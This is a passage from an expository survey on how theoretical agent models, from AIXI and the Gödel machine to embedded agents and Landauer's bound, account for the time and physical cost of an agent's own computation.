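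### What a clock made of tokens leaves out

Counting tokens makes experiments repeatable, because the results don't depend on how busy a server is. Wen and colleagues found that whole runs took about 0.0473 seconds per token plus a fixed 335 seconds, a formula that fitted the data almost perfectly. When they ran the games on a real clock, with one step every six minutes, AgileThinker still did best in all three. In Freeway it scored 0.88, against 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planning agent.

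The fixed part hardly matters in a long run. A hundred steps of 8,000 tokens take over ten hours at this speed, and the fixed 335 seconds are less than 1 per cent of that. It matters more when steps are short. Fifty tokens take 2.4 seconds, so a wait of half a second before the first token would add a fifth to the time the agent has to react. The intervals in these experiments are also long compared with real traffic. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, their fastest setting of 4,000 tokens gives the agent about three minutes between movements of the cars.

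A large model usually takes longer to generate a token than a small one on the same machine, so the same token budget gives them different amounts of time. Wen and colleagues warn against using their scores to compare different models, since models also divide text into tokens differently. A count of generated tokens also leaves out the time a model spends reading, including reading the new observations that Schneider and colleagues insert while it reasons. A token clock stops while an agent waits for a tool or a subagent, because the agent generates nothing, even though the environment keeps changing.

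## Universal agents with limited computing time

Training in a moving environment, such as a video game, prepares an agent for that kind of environment. Theorists design universal agents to do well in every environment that a computer program could generate. The best known, AIXI, is defined as if computation took no time. Other universal agents differ from it in whether their computation is limited and whether their model of the world includes that computation. An agent's computing time can be limited even if its model leaves the computation out.

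| Agent | Does it have a limit on its computation? | Does its model of the world contain that computation? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No |
| AIXItl, which chooses among short, fast programs | Yes, one that the designer sets | No |
| Agents with a speed prior, which expect the world to be quick to compute | No set limit per decision | No, it contains only the environment's computation |
| Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code | Yes, one operation per time step | Yes, as far as its axioms describe it |
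| Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and embedded Bayesian agents, which can predict their own actions | No | It contains the resulting actions, but not the time they take |

### AIXI's formula

In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p with U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

The symbols have these meanings:

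- aₖ is the action in cycle k, eₖ is the percept that follows it, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- rₖ is the reward, which is part of the percept eₖ.
- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. It reads each action before it prints the next percept.
- p is a program that makes U print exactly these percepts in response to these actions. Each such program is a hypothesis about the environment.
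- ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

The sums run over the percepts the environment might return. The maxima come between them because AIXI chooses each later action after seeing the earlier percepts.

Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program gives 1 point for pressing the left button and nothing for the right, and the longer one does the reverse. Pressing left then scores 2⁻¹⁰ and pressing right scores 2⁻¹³, so AIXI presses left.

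The AIXI formula numbers the cycles but has no term for how long a cycle takes. Hutter illustrates this with a message encrypted by a public key. The decryption rule is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. Applying the rule means finding the prime factors of the key, which is extremely slow. In the formula, however, this computation takes no time, so AIXI would save none by using an outside computer.

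No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them run forever without printing the next percept. No general procedure can identify all the programs that do this. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of ξ would rise towards the true value, but it could never calculate how large the remaining error was.

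*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no algorithm is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's action, even if it may revise its answer any number of times. Some algorithm is guaranteed to settle if the agent may instead take any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The margin helps because two actions can have exactly equal values, and the algorithm's estimates may then keep switching which one ranks higher forever.

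### AIXItl

AIXItl, Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI, chooses among programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents, whereas the programs in AIXI's formula are candidate environments. In each cycle, each candidate outputs a proposed action and a number w, its estimate of the reward it can expect from then on.

A candidate could win every comparison by claiming a huge reward, so Hutter admits only candidates with valid claims. A claim is valid if it never exceeds the reward that the candidate would really get on average under ξ. If a candidate can expect 6 points, it may claim 5 but not 8. AIXItl requires a formal proof that the candidate's claims are valid in every cycle and for every possible history. The algorithm works as follows:

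1. It writes out every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a third limit that the designer chooses, and checks whether the string proves that some program's claims are always valid.
2. It keeps the programs with such proofs and discards any longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history so far. If a program doesn't finish within t steps, its claim counts as zero.
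4. It takes the action that the program with the highest claim suggests, receives the next percept, and returns to step 3.

Hutter proves that no program within the three limits makes a higher valid claim than AIXItl. The theorem compares claims instead of rewards, so AIXItl may pass over a program that acts well but can't justify a high claim in time. Hutter adds that a program may have to continue a strategy that another program began, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

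There are about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, so each cycle takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, that is about 10³³ steps, or 40 million years on a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second. The search for proofs of up to l_P bits takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps before the first cycle. Even if proofs of 200 bits were enough, the search would take about 6 × 10⁶⁴ steps, and Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they describe.

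Hutter's theorem about AIXItl assumes that the environment waits while the agent computes. It compares AIXItl with programs of length at most l that take at most t steps per cycle, although AIXItl takes about 2ˡ times as long. If the environment kept changing during the computation, the best of these programs, run alone, would act long before AIXItl.

The designer also sets t in advance, and AIXItl can't change it. In the road-crossing example, AIXItl would give the frog the same thinking time beside the road as in front of a car. In the model, a larger t can't lower the highest claim, because every program that finished before still finishes and more may finish, but with moving traffic the extra steps could kill the frog. The candidates' thinking is also hidden from the environment, like AIXI's, and Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring claim that none of the older agents can predict changes to its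 own computer.

### Speed priors

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent starts with. AIXI's prior depends only on the length of programs, so a short program that needs a billion years to produce the next percept counts as much as a fast one of the same length. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a version of their own:

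S_Kt(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

Here x is the data so far, p runs over the programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior uses 2^(−2ℓ(p)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so it penalises long programs more heavily.

Suppose one program has 10 bits and prints the data in 1,024 steps, while another has 15 bits and takes 32 steps. If only length determines weight, the shorter program has 32 times the weight of the other. Under S_Kt they have equal weight, because the shorter program takes 32 times as long. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the shorter program again has 32 times the weight.

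Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt predicts well when a fairly fast program can estimate the probabilities that generate the data. On average, it makes at most L + 2D + 2√(LD) errors, where L is the average number made by a predictor that knows those probabilities and D grows logarithmically with the number of predictions. For deterministic data, L is 0, so the number of errors grows only logarithmically. Filan and colleagues also prove a similar result for Schmidhuber's prior on deterministic data, but leave the random case open.

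Both priors are computable, but not in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues' method for computing S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2ⁿ) for n symbols of data. For n = 10, that is a number with 309 digits. Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time, or polynomial time if a fast program generates the data. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still call versions of AIXI with a speed prior impractical.

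The formula includes t(p, x), the running time of a possible environment, but not the agent's own running time. An agent with a speed prior expects the world to take little computation. This can shorten the agent's calculations by letting it neglect slow programs, but the prior doesn't determine when the agent should stop calculating.

### Thinking time in measures of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's theory into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score:

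Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V_μ(π) is the total reward π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) object in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that two agents with the same behaviour get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation and would never act in practice.

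Schaul and colleagues replace K(μ) with ℓ(μ) + log τ(μ), where ℓ(μ) is the length of a description of the environment and τ(μ) is the environment's running time. Like a speed prior, this gives less weight to slow environments. The agent's thinking time needs separate treatment, and they consider two ways to include it.

Schaul and colleagues reject the idea of giving the agent unlimited time and adjusting its reward for the resources it used, because "hyperactive" agents can exploit this by acting very fast and at random. Suppose the score is the reward divided by the time taken. A careful agent that earns 0.9 points in 100 seconds scores 0.009, while an agent that acts at random and earns 0.01 points in a thousandth of a second scores 10.

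Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same total time. A hyperactive random agent could still win if the tester added up rewards, since it could finish 100,000 games in 100 seconds and collect 1,000 points. They therefore average the reward over completed games, which gives the random agent 0.01 and the careful one 0.9. An agent may spend part of its time practising without a score, but it can't return to practising once it decides to start the scored part.

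An average score alone doesn't account for speed, because an agent that earned 0.9 in ten seconds would tie with one that needed a hundred. Schaul and colleagues recommend the real-time loop with "pass" as the null action, which penalises slow agents. An agent can do well on such a test without a model of its own speed if its designer chose that speed well.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine reasons about its own running time. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that performs one elementary operation per time step while its environment also moves forward. The hardware keeps a clock, and the machine's life ends at step T. Its utility at any moment is the reward it can expect from then until T:

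u(s, Env) = E[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

where s is the whole state of the machine, including its memory and programs, and Env is the state of the environment. The first software has one part that deals with the environment and another that searches for proofs. The machine may replace any of this software, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the replacement is worthwhile.

The proofs start from axioms the designer supplies. These describe how each instruction changes the machine's state, what rewards and costs follow from events and operations, how the environment may behave, what the memory contained at the start, and what the utility function is. They also include the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The machine can thus prove statements about its own program, such as how many steps a routine will take.

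A Gödel machine can read its own memory and treat the contents as a theorem, but reading takes time. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine starts reading four bits at step 7,770,000 and obtains a theorem about their values at step 7,775,555. Some values, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change while the machine is reading them.

Proofs take time too, so the machine has to prove that a change will be worthwhile at some later step t₁. The theorem it needs, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem, has the form

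u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs the new code, and if it is 0, it carries on as before. Once the machine has a proof, it follows a fixed routine:

1. It checks whether there is still time to set the switchbit before t₁. If there isn't, the proof is useless and the search continues.
2. If there is, it sets the switchbit to 1 and waits until the clock has passed t₁.
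3. It hands control to the new code, which may then overwrite the old software.

Suppose the old program earns 1 point per step and would never find anything better. The new one would earn 1.5 points per step, but installing it takes 10,000 steps that earn nothing. With 500,000 steps left at t₁, switching gives 735,000 points instead of 500,000. With 20,000 steps left, it gives 15,000 instead of 20,000, so no correct proof that switching is better exists. Switching earns more only if more than 30,000 steps remain.

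If the switchbit stays at 0, the old program keeps looking for other improvements, so the utility of not switching includes any it would find. A target theorem therefore shows that switching now has higher utility than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that this single comparison covers all the levels of deciding how to decide and already counts the time spent on proofs.

This answers the regress problem for changes to the software but not for the first program, which runs without proof that it is worth running. If the designer gives half of each second to the proof search and the search never succeeds, the machine wastes half its running time. It can stop searching only after it has proved that stopping is better.

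Some such proofs could be short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a Gödel machine starts with AIXItl as its program for dealing with the environment, and it could earn the highest possible reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. It might quickly prove that it should abandon AIXItl's enormous preparation and start pressing. In another example, the fridge is empty at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to find the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying.

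Other proofs may take far too long to find. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time equal to its probability. In a language of 50 instructions, a particular program of five instructions has a probability of about 1 in 300 million. If it takes 1,000 steps to write its proof, a machine that does a billion steps per second should find it in less than an hour. A program of 20 instructions has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁴, and finding it would take the same machine about 3 × 10²⁰ years if it also needed 1,000 steps.

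Some useful changes can't be proved useful. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber grants that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and replies that humans can't do much without a proof either. But engineers often adopt a faster program because it did well in tests. The Gödel machine could use test results only if its axioms let it prove something from them.

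False axioms can also lead the machine to false conclusions. If the axioms state that the processor runs at a constant speed, but it slows down when hot, the machine might "prove" that it can plan its route and still reach the shop by half past eight, even though it can't. Schmidhuber suggests probabilistic axioms for unreliable hardware, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. Within these limits, the Gödel machine models its clock, its memory and the time its reasoning takes.

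### Agents that predict their own actions

All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable, but AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. If two AIXIs played chess, neither could include its real opponent among its hypotheses.

Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor removed this obstacle in 2015 with reflective AIXI. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Reflective AIXI and the programs among its hypotheses all consult this oracle, so the worlds it considers possible can include an agent like itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, states that an algorithm that keeps revising its answers can approximate this agent. Wyeth and Hutter also call the agent a "computationally unbounded model",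 so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own computer.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own later actions and uses those predictions to plan only one step ahead. This shifts computation from search to prediction, and the ideal version still considers more policies and environments than any machine could.

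*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to groups of agents. Its embedded Bayesian agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent, its learning and everything around it. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about others. Two identical copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma each expect the other to choose as they do, so both cooperate. Genewein and colleagues say that this theory deals with AIXI's failure to see itself, and other agents of its kind, as part of the environment.

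These agents model their own agent function but not the running time of their agent program. Meulemans and colleagues measure how similar two agents are by how well their programs compress together, but a program's running time can't be inferred from its length. If the offer in the Prisoner's Dilemma expired after ten seconds, two copies of an agent might correctly predict that both would cooperate but still be reasoning when time ran out.

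An agent that treats its own actions as part of the world can mispredict even its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both. But none of joint AIXI's hypotheses can reproduce the calculation that chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

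Their test environment returns the agent's last action as its percept. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability of the agent's percepts under joint AIXI's model approaches zero as the sequence grows. Under AIXI's model, that probability always stays above some fixed positive value, because the model takes the actions as given instead of predicting them.

A small correction restores some learning. The universal distribution leaves some probability for the case in which no further percept arrives. If it gives 0.6 to one percept and 0.1 to the other, the correction divides both by 0.7, which raises the first to about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the corrected model learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They leave open whether it also learns to predict random environments. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the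 harmful actions itself, so the failure may never occur when the agent is in control.

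## Agents computed by their own environment

AIXItl and the Gödel machine have limited computing time, but each runs on a computer that is separate from its environment. A real computer can overheat, lose power or get a faster processor, which changes how much thinking it can do. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) set out to define the best agent for a world where such things happen. They build the definition in three steps, each moving more of the agent into its environment.

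### Limits on time and memory

Orseau and Ring begin by combining bounded optimality with a universal prior like AIXI's. The agent's program can run for at most a fixed number of computation steps per cycle, and the program and its working memory must together fit in a fixed number of bits. In each cycle, the program receives the latest observation and returns an action and the program that will run in the next cycle. If it doesn't finish in time, default values replace both outputs.

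The agent can remember an observation only by writing it into the next program. It can also spread a long calculation over several cycles by writing the unfinished work into the next program. By contrast, Hibbard proves in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent separate from its environment, with enough computing power to evaluate every option exactly, never changes its program if it changes only for a strict improvement.

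### Code and memory inside the environment

In the next version, the agent only proposes its successor, and the environment determines which program runs. A power cut may erase part of the proposed program, or engineers may replace it with a better one. The environment can read and write the agent's memory directly, so the theory no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations.

Orseau and Ring say that an agent computed by its own environment could in principle predict that humans will update its code. The older agents can't, although outsiders could offer a Gödel machine new code with a proof that it is better.

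But an environment that can read an agent's code can also reward that agent less than others. For every agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent does as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. Hibbard reports a related result of theirs about an environment that can alter the agent's memory. Every agent that chooses predictably gets no reward there, while an agent that picks at random between two actions gets 1/2 on average.

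In this version, an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the agent's code and returns the result immediately. Thinking again takes no time, but the results are no longer safe.

### The environment runs the program

Orseau and Ring finally remove the outside computer and let the environment carry out the agent's computation. The best agent is

π\* = argmax V(π₁), over all initial programs π₁ of at most l bits

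V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- π₁ is the program that the programmers write, and πₜ is what the environment has turned it into by step t.
- ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability that the environment produces πₜ after the earlier states. It stands for everything known or believed about how the world works.
- u is the utility of the history so far, a number between 0 and 1.
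- γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1.
- l is the greatest length of the initial program.

The formula multiplies the utility of each step by the step's weight, adds up the results, and averages over everything the environment might do. It contains no actions or observations, because these are now events in the environment like any others.

The agent also no longer needs a separate time limit. When it had its own computer, someone had to specify how much that computer could do per cycle, but now the environment determines this. A program that overheats its processor slows down, and its value V reflects the loss. V also reflects the effects of every other by-product of thinking, provided that ρ describes the physics that produces it.

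The length limit l stays because nobody knows anything about the environment before the first step. A longer program can always contain answers to more situations, so without a limit the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the program can grow as far as the environment allows.

### Keeping a heart alive

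Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, every cell updates according to the state of its eight neighbours. The initial program is a square of cells, and the surrounding cells can be in any state. Some group of cells in the square is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

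The agent's thinking consists of cells switching on and off by the same rule that moves the gliders. Suppose each of ten steps has a weight of 0.1, and a glider will destroy an undefended heart at either the fourth or the eighth step. One program does nothing. Another immediately moves the heart using a crude method that works seven times in ten. A third calculates the glider's path for six steps and then always gets out of the way.

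| Program | Glider at step 4 | Glider at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Moves at once | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Calculates for six steps | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The calculating program is best if the probability of the early glider is below about 16 per cent. Otherwise, the program that moves at once is better.

The agent may drift away from its original cells, and its boundary may blur. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest treating πₜ as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates. The program does not have to represent that function, so the best program might protect the heart without containing a description of one.

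### Ranking programs from outside

An embedded agent's calculations change the world, so if it calculates the consequences of its actions, it has to include the effects of the calculation itself. Orseau and Ring say that they avoid this problem by computing the value of each program, given what the environment lets that program compute, and choosing the one with the highest value. The chosen program may or may not reason about itself, depending on which works better.

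This is right about the definition. In the example, the calculating program scores 0.30 against an early glider whether or not it contains any information about its own delay. But someone has to rank the programs. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that write the initial program, such as the programmers, make genuine choices, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. A programmer who calculates V therefore uses time while the gliders keep moving, and her calculation has to cover a world that includes the calculation itself. Ranking the programs this way moves the self-reference problem from the agent to its designer, much as bounded optimality leaves the designer to find the best program. She can often ignore the problem, since her calculations may hardly affect the world in which the agent will run.

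### What the definition can answer

Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into" ρ. Hibbard calls the framework elegant and says that it can express any way of embedding an agent, but he concludes that it is not the basis of a solution because it doesn't specify how to calculate ρ. Wyeth and Hutter similarly think that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but makes too few assumptions to convince them that it is a useful theory of intelligence. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) more favourably describes it as a step towards a more realistic theory than AIXI, which assumes perfect memory and vast computing power.

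The criticism has less force in a world whose rules are known. In the Game of Life, a designer needs only probabilities for the surrounding cells. A square of 16 cells has 65,536 possible patterns, so she could run each in a thousand random surroundings and see which keeps its heart longest. A square of 400 cells has about 10¹²⁰ patterns, too many to test, but she could still compare two given designs.

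The formula can't identify the best program for our own universe or even describe what it would look like. It also leaves open which part of the world is the agent and what counts as the agent's death. Orseau and Ring say their framework makes it possible to discuss these questions. They grant that for narrow tasks the framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality, because it hides the loop of action and observation.

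### An agent inside a universal computer

Stronger assumptions about the environment make it possible to prove more. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) assume that the environment can simulate any algorithm and that every part of it changes by the same local rule. The Game of Life meets both conditions. Their agent is an automaton in a finite part of the grid, where some cells hold its input, some its output, and the rest its internal state.

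Lewandowski and colleagues show that the usual model of an agent that observes, remembers and acts still applies if the agent's internal state depends on the outside world only through the input cells. The separation between agent and environment then describes part of the grid and is no longer an assumption about the world.

An agent's finite internal state limits what it can do. Ten cells have 1,024 possible states, so an agent with ten internal cells and an unchanging input must repeat itself within 1,024 steps and can't count to 2,000. A larger agent can, but the grid is unbounded and can always produce behaviour too complex for any given agent.

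The environment may also need several ticks to simulate each of the agent's steps. After one tick, a cell's state depends on a block of 9 cells, and after two ticks on a block of 25. If one step of the agent took 1,000 ticks, a single cell's state at the end of the step could depend on about four million cells. An agent with fewer cells than that couldn't store the information needed to predict the cell's state exactly in every case.

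Such an agent may do better to keep learning than to look for one final solution. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure of this ability, which they call interactivity:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "future" is the agent's next stretch of inputs and outputs, and K is the length of the shortest program that prints it, with or without the past as input. An agent that always repeats one action scores close to zero, because a short program can print its future even without the past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict them. A high score requires complex behaviour that the past helps to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible score rises with the agent's capacity.

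They say the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt is speculative. One reason to doubt it is that an agent that keeps replaying the same long random recording would also score highly on interactivity, because its past behavior includes everything it will do later.

K is not computable in general, so their experiments used prediction errors instead. They compared a predictor that stopped learning with a copy that kept learning over the next ten steps. The score was the difference between the two predictors' total errors, so an agent whose predictor doesn't learn scores zero. The agents observed only their own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and learned to choose actions that raised the score.

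Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, kept their scores up by producing a slowly changing wave. Extra layers raised the scores substantially, and wider layers raised them a little. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, collapsed. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that their training method can be unstable in deep networks, which may partly explain the collapse. They didn't run any agent inside a universal environment, so the experiments don't measure the time that a simulated agent loses to its slower steps.

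### Predicting oneself

An agent's time limits also restrict how well it can predict itself. Demski and Garrabrant note that theories like AIXI's require the agent to be larger than its environment. An embedded agent can't be larger than the environment that contains it, and a complete simulation of itself would have to include the simulator.

Suppose an agent will make a choice at tick 1,000 and tries to predict it by simulating itself from tick 0. If the simulation runs at a tenth of the agent's speed, it has reached only tick 100 when the choice is due. But the agent at tick 100 was running a simulation too, which had reached tick 10, and the one inside that had reached tick 1. A simulation slower than the agent can't finish in time. One that matched the agent's speed would finish only when the choice happened, leaving no time for the overhead of simulating.

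This argument rules out only step-by-step simulation. A program whose last instruction is to choose left, whatever else it has calculated, can predict its choice by reading that instruction. A faster computer can also simulate the agent from outside.

Hibbard considers an agent deciding whether to acquire more computing power. It can't work out in time what it would do with the new hardware, because the simulation is slow and the environment keeps changing while it runs. He proposes that the agent learn a model of how valuable its past actions turned out to be, and use that model to estimate the value of an improvement. He cites work showing that a chess program's rating rises with its search depth in a roughly predictable way, so a designer can estimate the strength of a program that searches deeper before building it.

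Running faster doesn't help a program predict its own action if it is built to do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose it has to announce at noon whether it will press the left or the right button at one o'clock, and its code makes it press the other one. Any definite announcement will be wrong. It could instead announce a probability, as a logical inductor does for unproved claims, and press left if its stated probability of pressing left was below one half and right otherwise. Its best announcement is then exactly one half, because any other would be further from what happens. A faster observer could still predict which button the program will press, provided that the observer didn't influence its announcement.

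An agent sometimes has good reason to be unpredictable to others. In one game, one player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Hibbard simulated this game with programs that learned their opponent's habits from tables that grew with each win and shrank with each loss. Over a wide range of settings, one program ended up with all the computing resources. A program that chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability wins half its games on average, however much computing power its opponent has.

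### Wolpert's inference devices

A designer could avoid building a program that contradicts itself, but Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a limit that applies to every machine, including one built to be accurate. He defines an inference device by its setup, which includes the question it has to answer, and its conclusion, which is yes or no. Both depend on the history of the universe, since the device is part of it. The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees that it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

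Wolpert proves that no device can infer every yes-or-no quantity. Suppose a computer answers at noon by showing a green lamp for yes or a red lamp for no. Let H be the set of all states that the laws of physics allow the universe to be in at one o'clock if the green lamp is on at noon. The question for the computer is whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock.

- If the lamp is green, the universe will be in H, so "yes" is wrong.
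- If the lamp is red, the universe will be outside H, so "no" is wrong. This assumes that the laws never turn two different states into the same one, as in classical physics.

The question is about the world at one o'clock and doesn't mention the computer. The result holds however long the computer runs, even if it can do more than any Turing machine, and even if its program already contains the right answer. It also applies to observation and memory, since Wolpert can ask the same kind of question about the past. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017), he adds that the limits hold in a finite universe without chaos, and that the devices don't need to be able to refer to themselves.

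The theorem is narrow, though. Wolpert shows that for any single quantity there is some possible device that infers it, so another computer might answer the question about H. He grants that the limit often doesn't matter, because people usually want answers to particular questions. An astronomer's computer can predict an eclipse, since the lamp doesn't affect the moon. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long answering a question takes, so an agent can't use it to decide when to stop thinking.

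### Agents without a shared clock

Orseau and Ring, like Lewandowski and colleagues, number the steps of the agent and the environment together. *Against Time in Agent Models*, an online forum post, argues against this with an example from programming. One process reads the word "foo" from a database. Another then changes the database entry to "bar" and copies "bar" to a cache, a quick-access store. The first process then copies its old "foo" to the cache, so the cache no longer matches the database. Each process carried out its own steps in order, but nothing fixed the order of one process's steps relative to the other's.

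Agents and environments are also spread out in space, with many things happening at once. The post therefore suggests describing them as a graph of small local computations, with an arrow from each computation to those that use its result. One computation comes before another only if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. The agent is some part of this graph, and its boundary with the environment would be a set of computations through which all influence between the two passes, though the post describes this as not quite right.

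A commenter objects that standard models of this kind leave out the problem that motivates the post. In those models, each computation depends only on its fixed inputs and random noise, so the order in which the processes run can't change the result. If computations on both sides can read and write shared memory at any time, a clean boundary between them is also hard to find.

The objection matters for thinking time. A robot's signal to brake can prevent a crash only if it comes first, so the order of the two events determines whether such a graph has an arrow from the signal to the collision. To draw the graph, a modeller must either know in advance how long the robot will deliberate or include every small physical step of the processor and the car, so that the graph itself determines the order. With all those steps included, the graph may be far too large to use.

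## Energy, heat and other effects of computing

A robot's processor uses electricity and gives off heat while it computes whether to brake, whatever the result. Orseau and Ring's formula takes the physics of these effects as given. Physicists have calculated the minimum heat that some computations must produce, and engineers have measured how much energy real computers use.

### Landauer's bound

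In 1961 Rolf Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, studied an operation he called "restore to one", which sets a bit to 1 whatever its previous value. He modeled a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill, with the left valley standing for 0 and the right for 1. Someone who knows which valley the particle is in can move it without losing energy, because she recovers on the way down the energy she used to push it uphill. But a computer usually applies the same push whatever the data. If that push took the particle to the same final state from either valley without friction, the reverse motion would lead from one state to two different places, which the laws of mechanics don't allow. The operation therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

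The minimum heat follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

1. Before the operation, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Afterwards it is certainly 1, so its entropy is k ln 1 = 0.
3. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q.
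4. So Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a device that reaches the bound. A single molecule moves freely in a box, and its position in the upper or lower half represents the bit. A piston slowly pushes the molecule into the upper half while the temperature stays constant. The molecule's pressure at volume V is kT/V, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work. The molecule's energy doesn't change, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

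### Computing without erasing

Landauer's argument applies to operations that discard information. If a logic gate returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. He thought useful computers couldn't avoid such operations, because a machine that saved enough information to make each step reversible would fill its memory with intermediate results, and clearing them would produce the heat it had avoided.

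Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way round this. The saved history is not random, because it follows from the input, so a machine can clear it without erasing anything unknown:

1. Run the program and save every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which undoes each step and clears the history.

The reversible machine ends up with its input and the answer. Bennett adds in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) that it need not use much more time or memory than the original. On suitable hardware, its heat per step would approach zero as it ran more slowly. Landauer came to agree, and in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) he attributed the unavoidable energy penalty to discarding information.

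Physics sets no minimum energy for a step of thought, but an agent that keeps receiving observations must eventually clear its memory. Erasing an observation that it can't reconstruct from anything else takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per random bit.

### Tests of the bound

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the bound in 2012. *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020) describes how they used a laser to hold a silica bead two micrometres wide in a pair of valleys like Landauer's. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier, tilted the valleys so that the bead moved to the right, and raised the barrier again. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto report in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015) that the average heat fell to the Landauer bound when the erasure was slow.

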